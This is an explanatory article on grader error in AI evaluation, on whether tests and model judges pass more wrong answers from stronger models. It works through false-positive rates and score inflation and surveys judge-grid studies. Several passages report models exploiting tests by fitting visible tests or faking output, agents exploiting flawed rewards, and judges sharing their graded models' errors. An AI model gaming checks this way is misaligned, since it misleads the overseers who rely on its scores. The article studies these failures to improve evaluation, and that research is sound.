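# Whether graders wrongly pass more answers as the models they grade grow more capable

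## Grader errors and the rates that measure them

Researchers measure what an AI model can do by giving it a set of tasks and counting how many it gets right. A grader, which may be a set of software tests, a second AI model or a human reviewer, decides whether each output is correct. Graders of every kind sometimes reject correct work and sometimes pass wrong work, and both mistakes affect the published score.

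Wrongly passed answers have become a particular worry as models improve, because a more capable model may write more convincing wrong answers and may be better at getting past a weak check. If graders do pass more wrong answers from stronger models, some of the progress that benchmarks show may not be real. Whether the error rate rises can depend on how it is calculated, because the three common ways to express wrongly passed answers as a percentage can move in opposite directions.

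### From task to score

HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems, shows the steps. Each problem gives the model the opening line of a function and a short description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and a program runs the result against tests that the model has not seen. As *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) explains, a solution counts as correct only if it passes all of them. With one attempt per problem, the score is the share of problems passed. Some papers allow k attempts and report pass@k, the probability that at least one of them passes. If a model produces n samples for a problem and c of them pass, the estimate for that problem is

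1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In practice c counts the samples that passed, whether or not they were right, so a single false pass among the k attempts can turn a failed problem into a solved one.

On math benchmarks, the model answers in free text, so a program has to extract the final answer and compare it with a reference answer. In *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), Xin points out that the accuracy figure then depends on the checker's configuration, which papers almost never report. ("Verifier" is the usual word for a grader in reinforcement learning, where its verdict also serves as the training reward.) Xin rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms and ran them through four configurations of widely used checkers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of grader error, reports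 that the share of rewritten answers accepted ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%, depending on the configuration.

### What each kind of grader can miss

Unit tests run a piece of code and compare its result with the expected one, so they catch only the failures that someone thought to test for. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), Liu and colleagues generated many more test inputs for the HumanEval coding problems and exposed a good deal of wrong code that the original tests had passed. Code can also pass without doing the task at all. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes a deliberately faulty code grader that accepted programs fitted to the visible tests and programs that faked the printed output.

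Tests also reject correct work. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 grader defects found while building a test suite for software-revival tasks. Twenty-four caused graders to reject correct work, and two caused them to accept incorrect work. In all but one case, the developers had first blamed the model.

Rule-based answer checkers can reject correct answers that are written in a different form from the reference. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a probability problem whose reference answer is 448/15625. The model answered 0.028672, which is the same number, and the checker rejected it. Rule-based checkers pass wrong answers less often, but one in Xin's audit accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger.

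A model judge with a reference answer has a fairly narrow task. For example, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang et al., 2025) uses prompts that give the judge the reference and the extracted answer and have it decide only whether the two are mathematically equivalent. Such a judge inherits any mistake in the reference, and Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions are wrong. It can also get the comparison wrong, and some judges have approved a response that consisted of a single colon.

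A reference-free judge is given the problem and the answer but no known correct answer, so it has to find any error itself. Cai and colleagues describe their judge as receiving the problem and the model's solution, and in one of their cases the problem was to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which is −50. The evaluated model miscopied the series and then filled its response with empty answer boxes, but the judge passed it. A judge has more to miss when the material is longer. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions in live use. The judge caught about a fifth of the known defect patterns, and in one batch it reported no defects where human reviewers confirmed 23.

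Researchers usually check other graders against the verdicts of human reviewers, but human reviewers also make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi estimate an error rate of about 20% in PRM800K, a large set of human verdicts on individual steps of math solutions.

### Three rates and one identity

Write p for the evaluated model's capability, meaning its true success rate on the tasks in question. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct outputs that pass. Three further quantities describe wrong passes:

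- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs that pass, P(pass | wrong).
- The false share of passes is the share of passed outputs that are wrong, P(wrong | pass). Some papers call this the false-positive rate too, which causes a lot of confusion.
- Score inflation is the graded score minus p.

Correct outputs make up a fraction p of the total and wrong outputs the remaining 1 − p, so

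graded score = TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) presents this as the classical misclassification relationship and takes the standard method of solving it for p from Rogan and Gladen (1978). The other two quantities follow from the same relationship. The false share of passes is FPR·(1 − p) divided by the graded score. Score inflation is FPR·(1 − p) − (1 − TPR)·p, the share of outputs that are wrong but passed minus the share that are correct but failed.

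Inflation can therefore be negative. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a judge with a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.3 and a false-negative rate (the share of correct outputs that it rejects) of 0.1. A model that truly solves a share p of tasks gets a graded score of 0.3 + 0.6p. A model that solves 20% of tasks scores 42%, one that solves 75% scores 75%, and one that solves 90% scores 84%. The judge overstates scores for models below 75% and understates them for models above 75%, even though its error rates stay the same.

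The identity holds for any grader and any evaluated model, provided the two rates are averages over that model's outputs on those tasks, but the FPR may differ between models. Cai and colleagues assume constant rates in their formal analysis, and acknowledge that real errors can depend on what the response contains. The dispute is over whether the FPR stays constant as capability rises. This also matters for corrected scores. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that one shared calibration can bias comparisons when the judge's errors differ between models.

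Whether a pass is wrong also depends on what the grader is supposed to reward. Gupta and Joshi note that if it is supposed to reward valid reasoning, passing a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive.

### An example with 100 tasks

Suppose a weak and a strong model each attempt 100 tasks. The grader never rejects correct work, but it is much worse at catching the strong model's mistakes than the weak model's.

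| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate p | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Wrong outputs | 70 | 20 |
| FPR | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Wrong outputs that pass | 14 | 10 |
| All outputs that pass | 44 | 90 |
| False share of passes | 32% | 11% |
| Score inflation | 14 points | 10 points |

Although the FPR rises 2.5 times, the false share of passes falls by about two thirds and inflation falls by 4 points, because the strong model produces far fewer wrong outputs for the grader to pass. Even if the grader passed everything the strong model wrote, the false share would be 20%, below the weak model's 32%. Inflation, however, would exceed the weak model's 14 points if the FPR rose above 0.7.

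The true gap between the two models is 50 points, and the graded gap is 46. Had the FPR stayed at 0.2 for both, the strong model would have scored 84 and the graded gap would have been 40. In this case, a grader whose FPR rises as models improve happens to measure the gap between them more accurately.

So the question of whether graders wrongly pass more answers from more capable models is really three questions, and the same data can answer yes to one and no to another:

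- Of the answers that a stronger model gets wrong, does the grader pass a larger share? This is the FPR question, and it concerns how well the grader detects errors.
- Is an answer that has passed more likely to be wrong if a stronger model wrote it? This is the question about the false share of passes, and it matters most to someone who plans to use the passed work.
- Does the graded score overstate a stronger model by more points? This is the inflation question, and it matters for leaderboards and trend lines.

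### How large the errors are

Gupta and Joshi find that checkers which match final answers mostly err by rejecting correct work, while model judges mostly err by accepting wrong work. They stress that there are exceptions, because the more common error also depends on what the grader checks and who built it. The rates they report are hard to compare directly because the underlying studies use different denominators.

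Cai and colleagues report that one model judge produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems. These percentages are shares of all 500 answers, of which the judge passed 168 that were wrong and rejected 81 that were correct. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that the judge passed. At least 81 answers were correct, so at most 419 were wrong, and the FPR was at least 40%. By the same reasoning, the false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that the judge rejected, was at least 24%. If the evaluated model's true accuracy was near the 52% that the paper reports for it on this benchmark, the FPR was about 70%.

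Score inflation can be calculated directly from the counts. The judge's false passes outnumbered its false rejections by 87, which adds 17.4 points to the score. On the same benchmark, a rule-based checker made no false passes and rejected 52 correct answers, which lowers the score by 10.4 points. This model's score therefore differs by almost 28 points between the two graders.

Some model judges have FPRs far below 40% or 70%, so those rates can't be called typical. In the same paper, a small judge called TinyV graded answers that a rule-based checker had already rejected. Its FPR was 3%, and it passed 93% of the correct answers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of review comments made a similar point, which is easier than grading solutions, and it wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs. Gupta and Joshi mention a model grader, AceMath-7B-RM,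 that passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong answers in that test were synthetic corruptions, which may have been easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes.

Gupta and Joshi cite Huang and colleagues' finding that rule-based answer checkers on math had a precision of at least 0.99, meaning that at most 1% of the answers they passed were wrong. The checkers' average recall, or TPR, was 0.86 to 0.93, so they rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers. On general science questions, recall dropped to between 0.35 and 0.58. *TinyV* (2025), by Xu and colleagues, reports that 38.5% of rejected answers were correct. This differs from the false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that were rejected. If a checker rightly passes 800 of 1,000 answers and rejects the other 200, of which 77 are correct, then 38.5% of its rejections are wrong but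 its false-negative rate is only about 9% (77 of 877 correct answers).

The FPR of unit tests is harder to determine. Expanding HumanEval's tests 80-fold lowered pass@k by up to 19.3–28.9%, but this drop measures score inflation and is a poor guide to the FPR. For MBPP, another set of Python problems, Gupta and Joshi write that the original tests accept 15.3% of samples that extended tests reject, but it is unclear whether this is a share of all samples or only of the rejected ones. The extended tests are also fallible. In the underlying study, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Zhang checked the supposed false positives that training had rewarded in one model family and found that only about half were actually wrong code. The review's figure of 28.5% for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, is the share of sampled tasks on which a deliberate attacker could find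 some incorrect patch that passes, so it does not show how often ordinary wrong patches pass.

Few studies test different kinds of grader on the same material. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) did so with mathematical formulations of decision problems, some with planted faults and some without. In that paper a "positive" is a flagged fault, so the table converts its rates to match the definitions above.

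| Grader | Faulty formulations passed (FPR) | Clean formulations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Battery of tests | 52.3% | 0.0% |
| R1-distill judge | 56.8% | 1.7% |
| Qwen judge | 12.9% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash judge, one verdict | 8.3% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash judge, vote of five | 6.8% | 11.7% |

The test battery scored zero partly because the clean formulations had already passed it. Some of the planted faults are also debatable, and one kind provably changes no decision. Leaving out that kind and one other lowers the battery's FPR to 41.7%. Even so, the judges' FPRs range from 7% to 57%, so knowing only that a grader is a model judge does little to predict its FPR.

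Averages can also hide a few broken graders. In *VerifierBench* (2026), AI models wrote checking programs for other agents' tasks, and between 88% and 96% of the false rejections came from checkers that rejected every test case. Such a checker has an FPR of zero on its task, so it lowers the average FPR despite being useless.

Gupta and Joshi add that almost every rate in their survey comes from a fixed set of outputs. Such a rate measures a grader's error on those outputs, but doesn't show whether the error would change if a more capable model wrote the next set.

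## Why the false-positive rate might rise with capability, and why it might fall

The argument for a rising FPR assumes that more capable models make mistakes that are harder to catch, and that graders don't improve fast enough to compensate. For scores to also become more inflated, the FPR must rise faster than the number of wrong answers falls. That is a much stronger assumption, and it was false in the earlier example with 100 tasks, where the FPR rose but inflation fell.

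### Two early versions of the argument

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested a version of the argument in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The paper cites an earlier warning by Russell (2019) that better algorithms and larger models put agents at greater risk of overfitting their objectives.

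"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" (Pan et al., 2022) tested nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, a COVID outbreak, blood glucose control and an Atari game. Agents of different sizes were trained on each flawed reward, then scored on both that reward and the true reward it stood in for. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents grew. In one traffic case, the aim was to shorten commutes, but the flawed reward measured average speed. Small agents merged their cars onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger agents stopped their cars from merging, which kept the average speed high but left the passengers stuck.

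"More capable" mostly meant a larger network in these experiments. If capability means the true success rate p, the larger agents in those five cases were less capable. A numerical reward also has no passes and fails, so it has no FPR. The results support only the narrower claim that a bigger agent can be better at exploiting a flawed measure when training rewards it for doing so. This doesn't always make the true outcome worse. One flawed reward in the Atari game encouraged agents to stay alive while shooting as little as possible, and larger agents typically did better on the true reward as well.

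Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, came closer to the FPR question. They trained five language models of different capability to summarize one aspect of a passage and to critique such summaries. Human labelers found something to criticize about 20% less often in the most capable models' summaries than in the smallest models'. The drop could reflect a rise in p, if the better models made fewer mistakes, or a rise in the FPR, if they made mistakes that the labelers were more likely to miss.

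They therefore also looked only at summaries in which a labeler had found a flaw, and measured how often a model's critique of the summary was helpful. Critiques of larger models' summaries were helpful less often, which is close to a rise in the FPR. Looking only at these summaries may understate the effect, because it leaves out flaws that nobody noticed. In a separate experiment, labelers working alone found flaws in 54% of the best model's summaries, while labelers who could see model-written critiques found them in 78%.

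The same data gave less support to the second premise. As models grew larger, their ability to critique their own summaries improved faster than the summaries became harder to critique. Saunders and colleagues warned that they had no strong reason to think this was a fundamental trend.

### Convincing errors, shared errors and exploited tests

A wrong answer is easier to catch if it contradicts itself. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions. They describe strong models making an early slip, such as missing a case, and then reasoning consistently from it. Weak models made more surface errors, including self-contradictions. A separate model judge also found that such errors became rarer as capability rose. This is reasonable evidence, although a judge that misses more of the strong models' mistakes would also undercount their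 surface errors.

This route matters most for graders that read the work, because how convincing a program looks doesn't affect whether it passes a unit test. The nearest equivalent for code is a bug that appears only on unusual inputs, and such bugs may well make up a higher proportion of a strong programmer's mistakes.

Another route is for the judge and the evaluated model to make the same mistake. Zhou and colleagues found that reference-free judges tend to work out their own solution and compare it with the one they are grading. Take the simplest version, a judge that passes any answer matching its own. Its FPR is then

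P(judge wrong | model wrong) × P(same wrong answer | both wrong).

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one multiple-choice leaderboard with 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random. On another leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

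Their regression also implies that this effect depends on the judge. On the smaller leaderboard, raising one model's accuracy by a standard deviation goes with about 5 points more agreement if the other model has average accuracy, but only about 3 points if it is a standard deviation below average. On the larger leaderboard, the gain in the below-average case disappears. Shared errors should therefore raise the FPR most when the judge is also strong. But a weak judge gets more questions wrong, so its FPR could still be higher overall.

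Using a judge's answers as the answer key also shows how score inflation can fail to track the FPR. When Kim and colleagues did this, the judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. Such a judge marks correct answers wrong on any question it gets wrong itself, and a stronger model answers more of those questions correctly.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measured the FPR directly across 132 pairings of 12 models and found that judges accepted more wrong answers when the evaluated model's solutions were more similar to their own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to theirs, even after controlling for accuracy. Those scores combine correct and incorrect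 answers, so some of the advantage may have come from judges rejecting fewer correct answers.

The remaining route is test exploitation, passing a check without doing the task it was meant to measure. A more capable model may be better at working out what a test checks and writing an answer that satisfies only that. But the same skill also helps it do the task properly. Whether it looks for a shortcut depends on its training as well as its ability, so capability alone doesn't determine whether test exploitation raises or lowers the false-positive rate.

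### Harder mistakes or harder tasks?

The FPR can also rise even if a model's mistakes are no better hidden. As a model improves, it tends to solve the easy tasks first, so its remaining wrong answers are concentrated on hard ones. If the grader is worse at catching errors on hard tasks, its average FPR goes up.

Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy and 50 hard tasks, and the grader passes 10% of wrong answers on easy tasks and 40% on hard ones, whichever model wrote them.

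| | Easy: wrong answers (passed) | Hard: wrong answers (passed) | All: wrong answers (passed) | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 40 (4) | 40 (16) | 80 (20) | 25% |
| Strong model | 10 (1) | 30 (12) | 40 (13) | 32.5% |

The FPR rises by 7.5 points even though the grader treats the two models identically on every task. To separate this from a real change on the same task, let wᵢ be the share of a model's wrong answers that fall in task group i, and FPRᵢ the rate within that group. The difference between two models is then exactly

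ΔFPR = Σ w̄ᵢ·ΔFPRᵢ + Σ FPR̄ᵢ·Δwᵢ,

where Δ is the strong model's value minus the weak model's and a bar marks the average of the two. The first sum is the change within task groups, which is zero here. The second is the change in which tasks the model fails, and it accounts for all 7.5 points.

The extra false passes make a leaderboard just as inaccurate whatever caused them, but the cause matters for predictions. If only the mix of tasks has changed, a weak model would show the same higher FPR on a harder benchmark, and better tests for the hard tasks would fix the problem.

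This explanation requires graders to miss a larger share of wrong answers on hard tasks, and for model judges the evidence is against that. Zhou and colleagues split problems into four difficulty groups using the models' average success rate. Judges accepted fewer correct answers as the problems got harder, but their FPR showed no clear trend. One possible reason is that a judge that solves a problem incorrectly will disagree with most answers, whether right or wrong. The mix of models probably also favored finding a higher FPR on hard problems, even if difficulty itself had no effect, which makes the lack of a trend stronger evidence. Strong models rarely fail easy problems, so the wrong answers on those problems came disproportionately from weak models, whose errors are easier to catch. However, judges that reasoned at length handled wrong answers differently, so the result may not carry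 over to them.

Test suites may behave differently. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found that the gap between scores on visible tests and scores on stricter hidden tests widened as coding tasks got larger.

The best way to rule out a change in the mix of tasks is to compare wrong answers to the same problems. Zhou and colleagues calculated the FPR only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once, and it still rose with the evaluated model's capability. The drawback is that this restriction excludes the easy problems that strong models never fail. Each problem should also have the same weight in every model's rate, or the mix can still shift within the restricted set.

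*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reported that stronger judges were more likely to prefer their own wrong answer to another model's correct one. But a judge that got a question wrong may simply be bad at judging answers to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) replaced the judge's answer with a different model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question, and measured how much more the judge favored its own. Under this matched comparison, only about half of the earlier findings of self-preference remained statistically significant.

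Matching can even reverse a trend. On one set of open-ended instructions, the rate at which Qwen2.5 judges preferred their own inferior response fell from 49.8% at the smallest size to 22.3% at 32 billion parameters. But its excess over the rate at which they preferred another model's inferior response rose from about zero to 11.9 points. The small judges were close to guessing, so their high raw rate was little evidence of whose answer they favored.

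Shared errors could also be a task-mix effect, if hard questions have tempting wrong options. Goel and colleagues found that mistakes became more similar as capability rose across 130 models, then checked whether question difficulty explained the trend. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they concluded that difficulty wasn't a significant confounder.

Comparing models on the same problems doesn't protect against mistakes in the answer key. Suppose 4 of 100 reference answers are wrong and both models answer those four questions correctly. The weak model gets 60 other questions wrong and the strong model gets 6, so the benchmark records 64 and 10 failures. A perfect judge would pass the four correct answers, so its measured FPR would be 6% for the weak model and 40% for the strong one. As a model makes fewer real mistakes, errors in the key account for a larger share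 of its recorded failures. Researchers who find a steep rise in FPR among very strong models need to check for these errors by hand.

### Reasons the rate might fall

Stronger models may be better at working out what a task requires. Zhao and colleagues found a smaller gap between visible and hidden test scores for more capable models, which they attributed to the models inferring the intended design better and writing less brittle code. That gap measures score inflation, though, which can fall without the false-positive rate falling.

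The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs that the grader passes. As a model improves, the FPR falls only if the number of wrong outputs that pass shrinks by a larger proportion than the number that the grader catches. Writing fewer programs that fit only the visible tests helps lower the FPR, because those programs are wrong but pass. But a capable coding agent that can run the tests itself will also fix nearly everything they catch. Almost all of its remaining wrong outputs, even if there are very few of them, then pass, and the FPR approaches 100%.

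Developers can also train models not to exploit tests. If they succeed more with each generation, exploitation could fall even as the ability to exploit rises. But it is hard to tell which passes to discourage. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that no method using only the grader's verdicts and the rest of the training record can guarantee fewer wrong passes without giving up correct answers, because the record looks the same whichever passed answers are wrong. Checking some passed answers for true correctness removes this obstacle. In their experiments, a correction based on such checks reduced wrong passes and increased correct answers.

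The second premise is also open to challenge, because developers can replace the judge with a stronger one. The benefit seems to depend on whether the new judge is related to the model it grades. Lu and colleagues found that judges that were better at solving the problems had a slightly lower FPR on other model families' answers, but a higher FPR on their own answers and those of related models. The higher FPR seems to conflict with the improvement in self-critique that Saunders and colleagues saw. One difference is that Saunders and colleagues required their models to critique every summary, whereas a judge giving a verdict can find nothing wrong. A model may be able to name a flaw when required to write a critique, but still pass the same answer when asked only for a verdict.

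### When a rising FPR inflates scores

False passes add FPR(p)·(1 − p) to the graded score. As capability rises, the first factor may grow but the second shrinks. Differentiating with respect to p gives

FPR′·(1 − p) − FPR,

which is positive only if

FPR′/FPR > 1/(1 − p).

The left side is the proportional growth of the FPR per unit of added capability. The right side grows as p approaches 1, so the condition becomes harder to meet as models improve. If a model's true success rate rises from 50% to 51%, an FPR of 30% has to rise above 30.6% for false passes to add more to the model's score than before. If the true success rate rises from 90% to 91%, the same FPR has to rise above 33.3%.

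For two models, the FPR must grow by a larger factor than the share of wrong answers shrinks:

FPR₂/FPR₁ > (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂).

Suppose a weaker model solves 60 of 100 tasks, a stronger one solves 80, and the grader never rejects correct work. If the false-positive rate is 20% for the weaker model, the grader passes 8 of its 40 wrong answers. The stronger model gives only 20 wrong answers, so its false-positive rate would have to exceed 40% for the grader to pass more than 8 of them.

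| | Weaker model | Stronger model, FPR 30% | Stronger model, FPR 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong outputs that pass | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Graded score | 68% | 86% | 90% |
| Score inflation | 8 points | 6 points | 10 points |
| False share of passes | 11.8% | 7.0% | 11.1% |

With an FPR of 30%, the FPR is up by half but inflation is down. With an FPR of 50%, inflation is up, but the false share of passes is still slightly lower than the weaker model's because the stronger model produces many more correct passes. The false share rises only if the FPR exceeds 53.3%. In general, it rises only if the FPR multiplied by the odds of a wrong answer, (1 − p)/p, rises.

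Inflation can shrink even while the FPR rises steadily, because more capable models give fewer wrong answers. If the FPR rises linearly from 10% for a model that solves nothing to 70% for one that solves nearly everything, false passes add 17.6 percentage points at a true success rate of 20%, 20.4 at 40%, 18.4 at 60% and 11.6 at 80%. With any linear rise, inflation peaks at or before a true success rate of 50%, so it can keep growing beyond that point only if the FPR accelerates. Inflation also can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so a model with a true success rate of 95% can gain at most 5 points.

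If the TPR is constant but below 1, more correct answers also mean more false rejections, so total inflation grows only if FPR′·(1 − p) is greater than FPR + (1 − TPR). But Zhou and colleagues found that judges accepted a slightly larger share of correct answers from stronger models. A rising TPR increases the graded score relative to the true score even if the FPR doesn't change.

These conditions compare models as their true success rate rises. Training against a flawed grader can lower it instead. Moya and colleagues assume a fixed grader that accepts all correct work, and show when training raises the graded score while reducing correctness. With s as the graded score and f as the false share of passes, it happens when

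s·f′ > (1 − f)·s′,

where the primes now mean change over training time. The left side is the correctness lost as wrong answers take up more of the passes, and the right side is the correctness gained from having more passes overall. Whenever s rises and p falls under this kind of grader, the FPR, the false share and inflation all go up together. That is the same pattern as in Pan and colleagues' five bad cases, where the flawed reward made agents worse at the real task.

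## Experiments that pair many judges with many models

Researchers can test whether a judge's false-positive rate (FPR) rises as the models it grades become more capable by having a group of models solve the same problems and then having each model judge all the answers. This produces a grid with a row for each judge and a column for each evaluated model. If the FPR rises along a row as the evaluated models get stronger, that judge is worse at catching stronger models' mistakes.

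Zhou and colleagues built such a grid with GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2 billion to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The problems came from 12 benchmarks: eight in mathematics (2,347 problems), one on college-level knowledge (1,196) and three on reasoning in ordinary language (901). Every problem has a known answer, which the researchers used to mark the models' answers right or wrong but did not show to the judges.

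Each model attempted every problem 64 times, and the researchers measured its capability by its share of correct attempts. Each judge then graded eight of those attempts, four correct and four wrong where the model had produced enough of each. The judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. If it never reached one, usually because it ran out of space, the researchers counted half a pass.

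In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B passed 32% of the wrong answers from the weaker Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. This false positive rate also rose with the graded model's capability in the other two subject areas, and for nearly all of the judges. The share of correct answers that judges passed changed much less. It was above 70% in most pairings and approached 100% for the strongest models.

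### What the same-problem comparison rules out

Zhou and colleagues calculated these FPRs on the problems that every model got wrong at least once. For each problem, they randomly chose one wrong answer from each model, and they averaged the results over eight such draws. The 32% and the 83% therefore come from the same problems in the same proportions, so a shift toward harder problems can't explain the difference.

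The figures also give every problem equal weight, so one that Qwen3-32B fails once in 64 attempts counts as much as one it fails every time. On a real benchmark, most of its wrong answers would come from the problems it usually fails. The 83% is good evidence that its mistakes are harder to catch, but its wrong answers might pass at a different rate on a leaderboard.

Mistakes in the answer key may still be a problem, because they can make a strong model's FPR look too high. Restricting the analysis to problems that every model got "wrong" keeps those with faulty references and drops many easy problems with correct references.

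To reduce mislabeling, Zhou and colleagues rechecked math answers with several answer-matching programs and two model graders that were given the reference answers. These checks can correct the label when a right answer was marked wrong for its unusual format, but they can't detect a mistake in the reference answer.

Even so, faulty references are unlikely to explain most of the rise. Suppose the judge really passed 32% of wrong answers from both models and 100% of correct ones, and that Qwen3-32B solved every problem with a faulty reference while Llama-3.1-8B solved none. If 10% of the references were faulty, Qwen3-32B's measured FPR would rise by about 7 points. To produce the full 51-point difference, 75% would have to be faulty.

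A more serious complication for this pair is that the judge and the stronger model are both Qwen models, and Lu and colleagues found that judges pass more wrong answers from related models. Some of the 51 points may therefore reflect family resemblance rather than capability. Family resemblance can't explain the whole pattern, because nine of the 15 judges come from other families and the FPR rose for nearly all 15. Zhou and colleagues give this pair as an illustration, so it would be a mistake to treat 51 points as the typical effect.

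### Why the judges missed these errors

One of the mathematics problems asks for the probability that two numbers, each chosen at random from the first six primes, have an even sum. The only even prime is 2, so the sum is even if both numbers are 2 or both are odd. The answer is 13/18.

Llama-3.1-8B listed the possible cases correctly but added up the probabilities of all of them, including the case where the sum is odd, and so concluded that an even sum was certain. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as judge, identified the contradiction and worked out the correct answer. GPT-4o left out the case where both numbers are 2 and got 25/36. The rest of its reasoning was consistent, and the same judge passed the answer, repeating GPT-4o's claim that both numbers had to be odd.

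The judge had solved this problem when grading Llama-3.1-8B, so it seems to have followed GPT-4o's reasoning instead of checking it independently.

GPT-4.1-mini searched for self-contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or facts, and missing final answers in 98,782 wrong answers from the set used to calculate the FPRs. It found these surface errors less often in answers from more capable models. But something else that changes with capability could explain why judges pass more of those models' wrong answers. A more direct test would take wrong answers from a single model and check whether judges pass more of those without surface errors.

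Judges may also make the same mistakes as the models they grade. Zhou and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B two different sets of instructions, one to check the answer step by step and the other to solve the problem before looking for errors. The FPR still rose with capability under both. This suggests that shared errors contribute too, because making the judge commit to its own solution should have weakened the trend considerably if persuasive writing were the only cause. However, the judge may have abandoned its own solution after reading the one it was grading.

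### Whether a stronger judge helps

The main grid used judges that reason only briefly. Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with two judges that reason at length, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in their "thinking" mode, and again found that the FPR rose with capability. They saw the same trend when they reran the mathematics experiments with Qwen3-235B, which has more than three times as many parameters as the largest open model in the main grid.

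The two reasoning judges, unlike the others, had a lower false positive rate on easier problems, so comparing models on the same problems matters more for these two.

Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at judging answers. Zhou and colleagues measured judging with balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers a judge passes and the share of wrong answers it rejects. Guessing gives 50%. On problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the judge's own success rate at solving problems (correlation above 0.9).

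The relationship was weaker on hard problems. On mathematics problems that the models solved 20% to 30% of the time on average, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of around 70%. On very easy problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, yet their balanced accuracies differed by about 10 points, so a model that knows the answer can evidently still miss a mistake in someone else's solution.

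A better judge also helped less as the evaluated model improved. When Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as judges, the gap between their FPRs narrowed for stronger evaluated models. On the strongest model's answers to the ordinary-language reasoning problems, both judges had an FPR above 50%, and GPT-4o's was higher. GPT-4o was still slightly better overall because it accepted more correct answers.

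### Whether answers that pass are less reliable

Zhou and colleagues also provide some evidence on the share of passes that are wrong. In one experiment, they used GPT-4o as a filter, kept only the answers it passed, and measured how many of those were correct, averaging over problems.

On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B before filtering and 2.5 points more accurate among the answers that passed. Across all the problems in each subject area, filtering usually narrowed the gap between a weaker and a stronger model by 30% to 50%.

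A filter narrows the gap between two models even if it treats both identically, so the evidence for a rising FPR has to come from the grid itself, not from these shrinking gaps. Suppose two models are right 60% and 70% of the time, and the filter passes every correct answer and 30% of wrong ones from each. The passed answers are then 83% and 89% correct, so a 10-point gap becomes about 5 points.

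Such a filter has few wrong answers to remove when the model is already accurate. On the same 181 problems, GPT-4o's filtering raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B's answers from 93.8% to 95.4%.

### Using one model's answers to grade another's

Kim and colleagues studied shared errors using stored answers to multiple-choice questions. They had 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. They used the most accurate model from each company or model family as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the other models. An answer passes if it matches the judge's. The judge never reads it, so persuasive writing can't affect whether it passes.

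More accurate models share more of their errors, and on HELM, choosing a judge from a different company helped less than one might expect. In Kim and colleagues' regression, coming from the same company added 2.2 percentage points to two models' agreement on errors, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy added about 5.5. The models' origins mattered more on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where sharing a company added 6.6 points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6, while a one-standard-deviation increase in accuracy added about 1.4.

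In one extreme case, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

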